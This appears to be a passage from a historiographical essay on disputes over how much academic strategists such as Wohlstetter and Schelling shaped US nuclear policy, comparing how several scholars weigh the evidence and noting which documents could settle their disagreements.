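*History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (2019) observes that scholars of nuclear weapons disagree about assumptions and methods as well as answers. Many arguments about the strategists involve such differences. Kaplan and Rosenberg both accept that RAND's briefing impressed McNamara in 1961 and that the resulting war plan was still enormous. Kaplan gives more weight to the briefing's effect on McNamara, because a secretary of defense had adopted an idea, while Rosenberg gives more weight to the plan's size, because the bombs would still have killed nearly as many people. Amadae could add that McNamara, by expecting analysts to present him with options, had already accepted RAND's way of making decisions.

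Judgments of academics' influence can depend on who counts as an academic. In Jackson's roundtable, the political scientist Bridget Coggins points out that Desch treats Albert Wohlstetter as a leading academic strategist, although he had no doctorate and did not become a professor of political science until 1964. Without him, the case for a golden age of academic influence looks considerably weaker. Coggins also asks why Desch leaves out Wohlstetter's wife, Roberta, a historian whose book on Pearl Harbor was read by officials.

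Documents could settle other disagreements. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* records that historians still dispute whether Brodie, Wohlstetter or Schelling first had the idea of stability, and that five scholars debated the question by email in February 2021. A dated draft could settle it. Amadae's link between Schelling and Carter's policy needs evidence that an official took the argument from Schelling or his readers. The charge that Schelling's ideas changed the bombing of North Vietnam depends partly on whether McNaughton consulted Schelling before or after drafting his plans.

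Kuklick's claim that advice only justifies decisions is easier to test case by case, by checking whether the advice or the decision came first. General White supported counterforce after the Navy's submarines had threatened his budget, so for him the theory was probably a convenient justification. McNamara, by contrast, heard the theory before he ordered the change.
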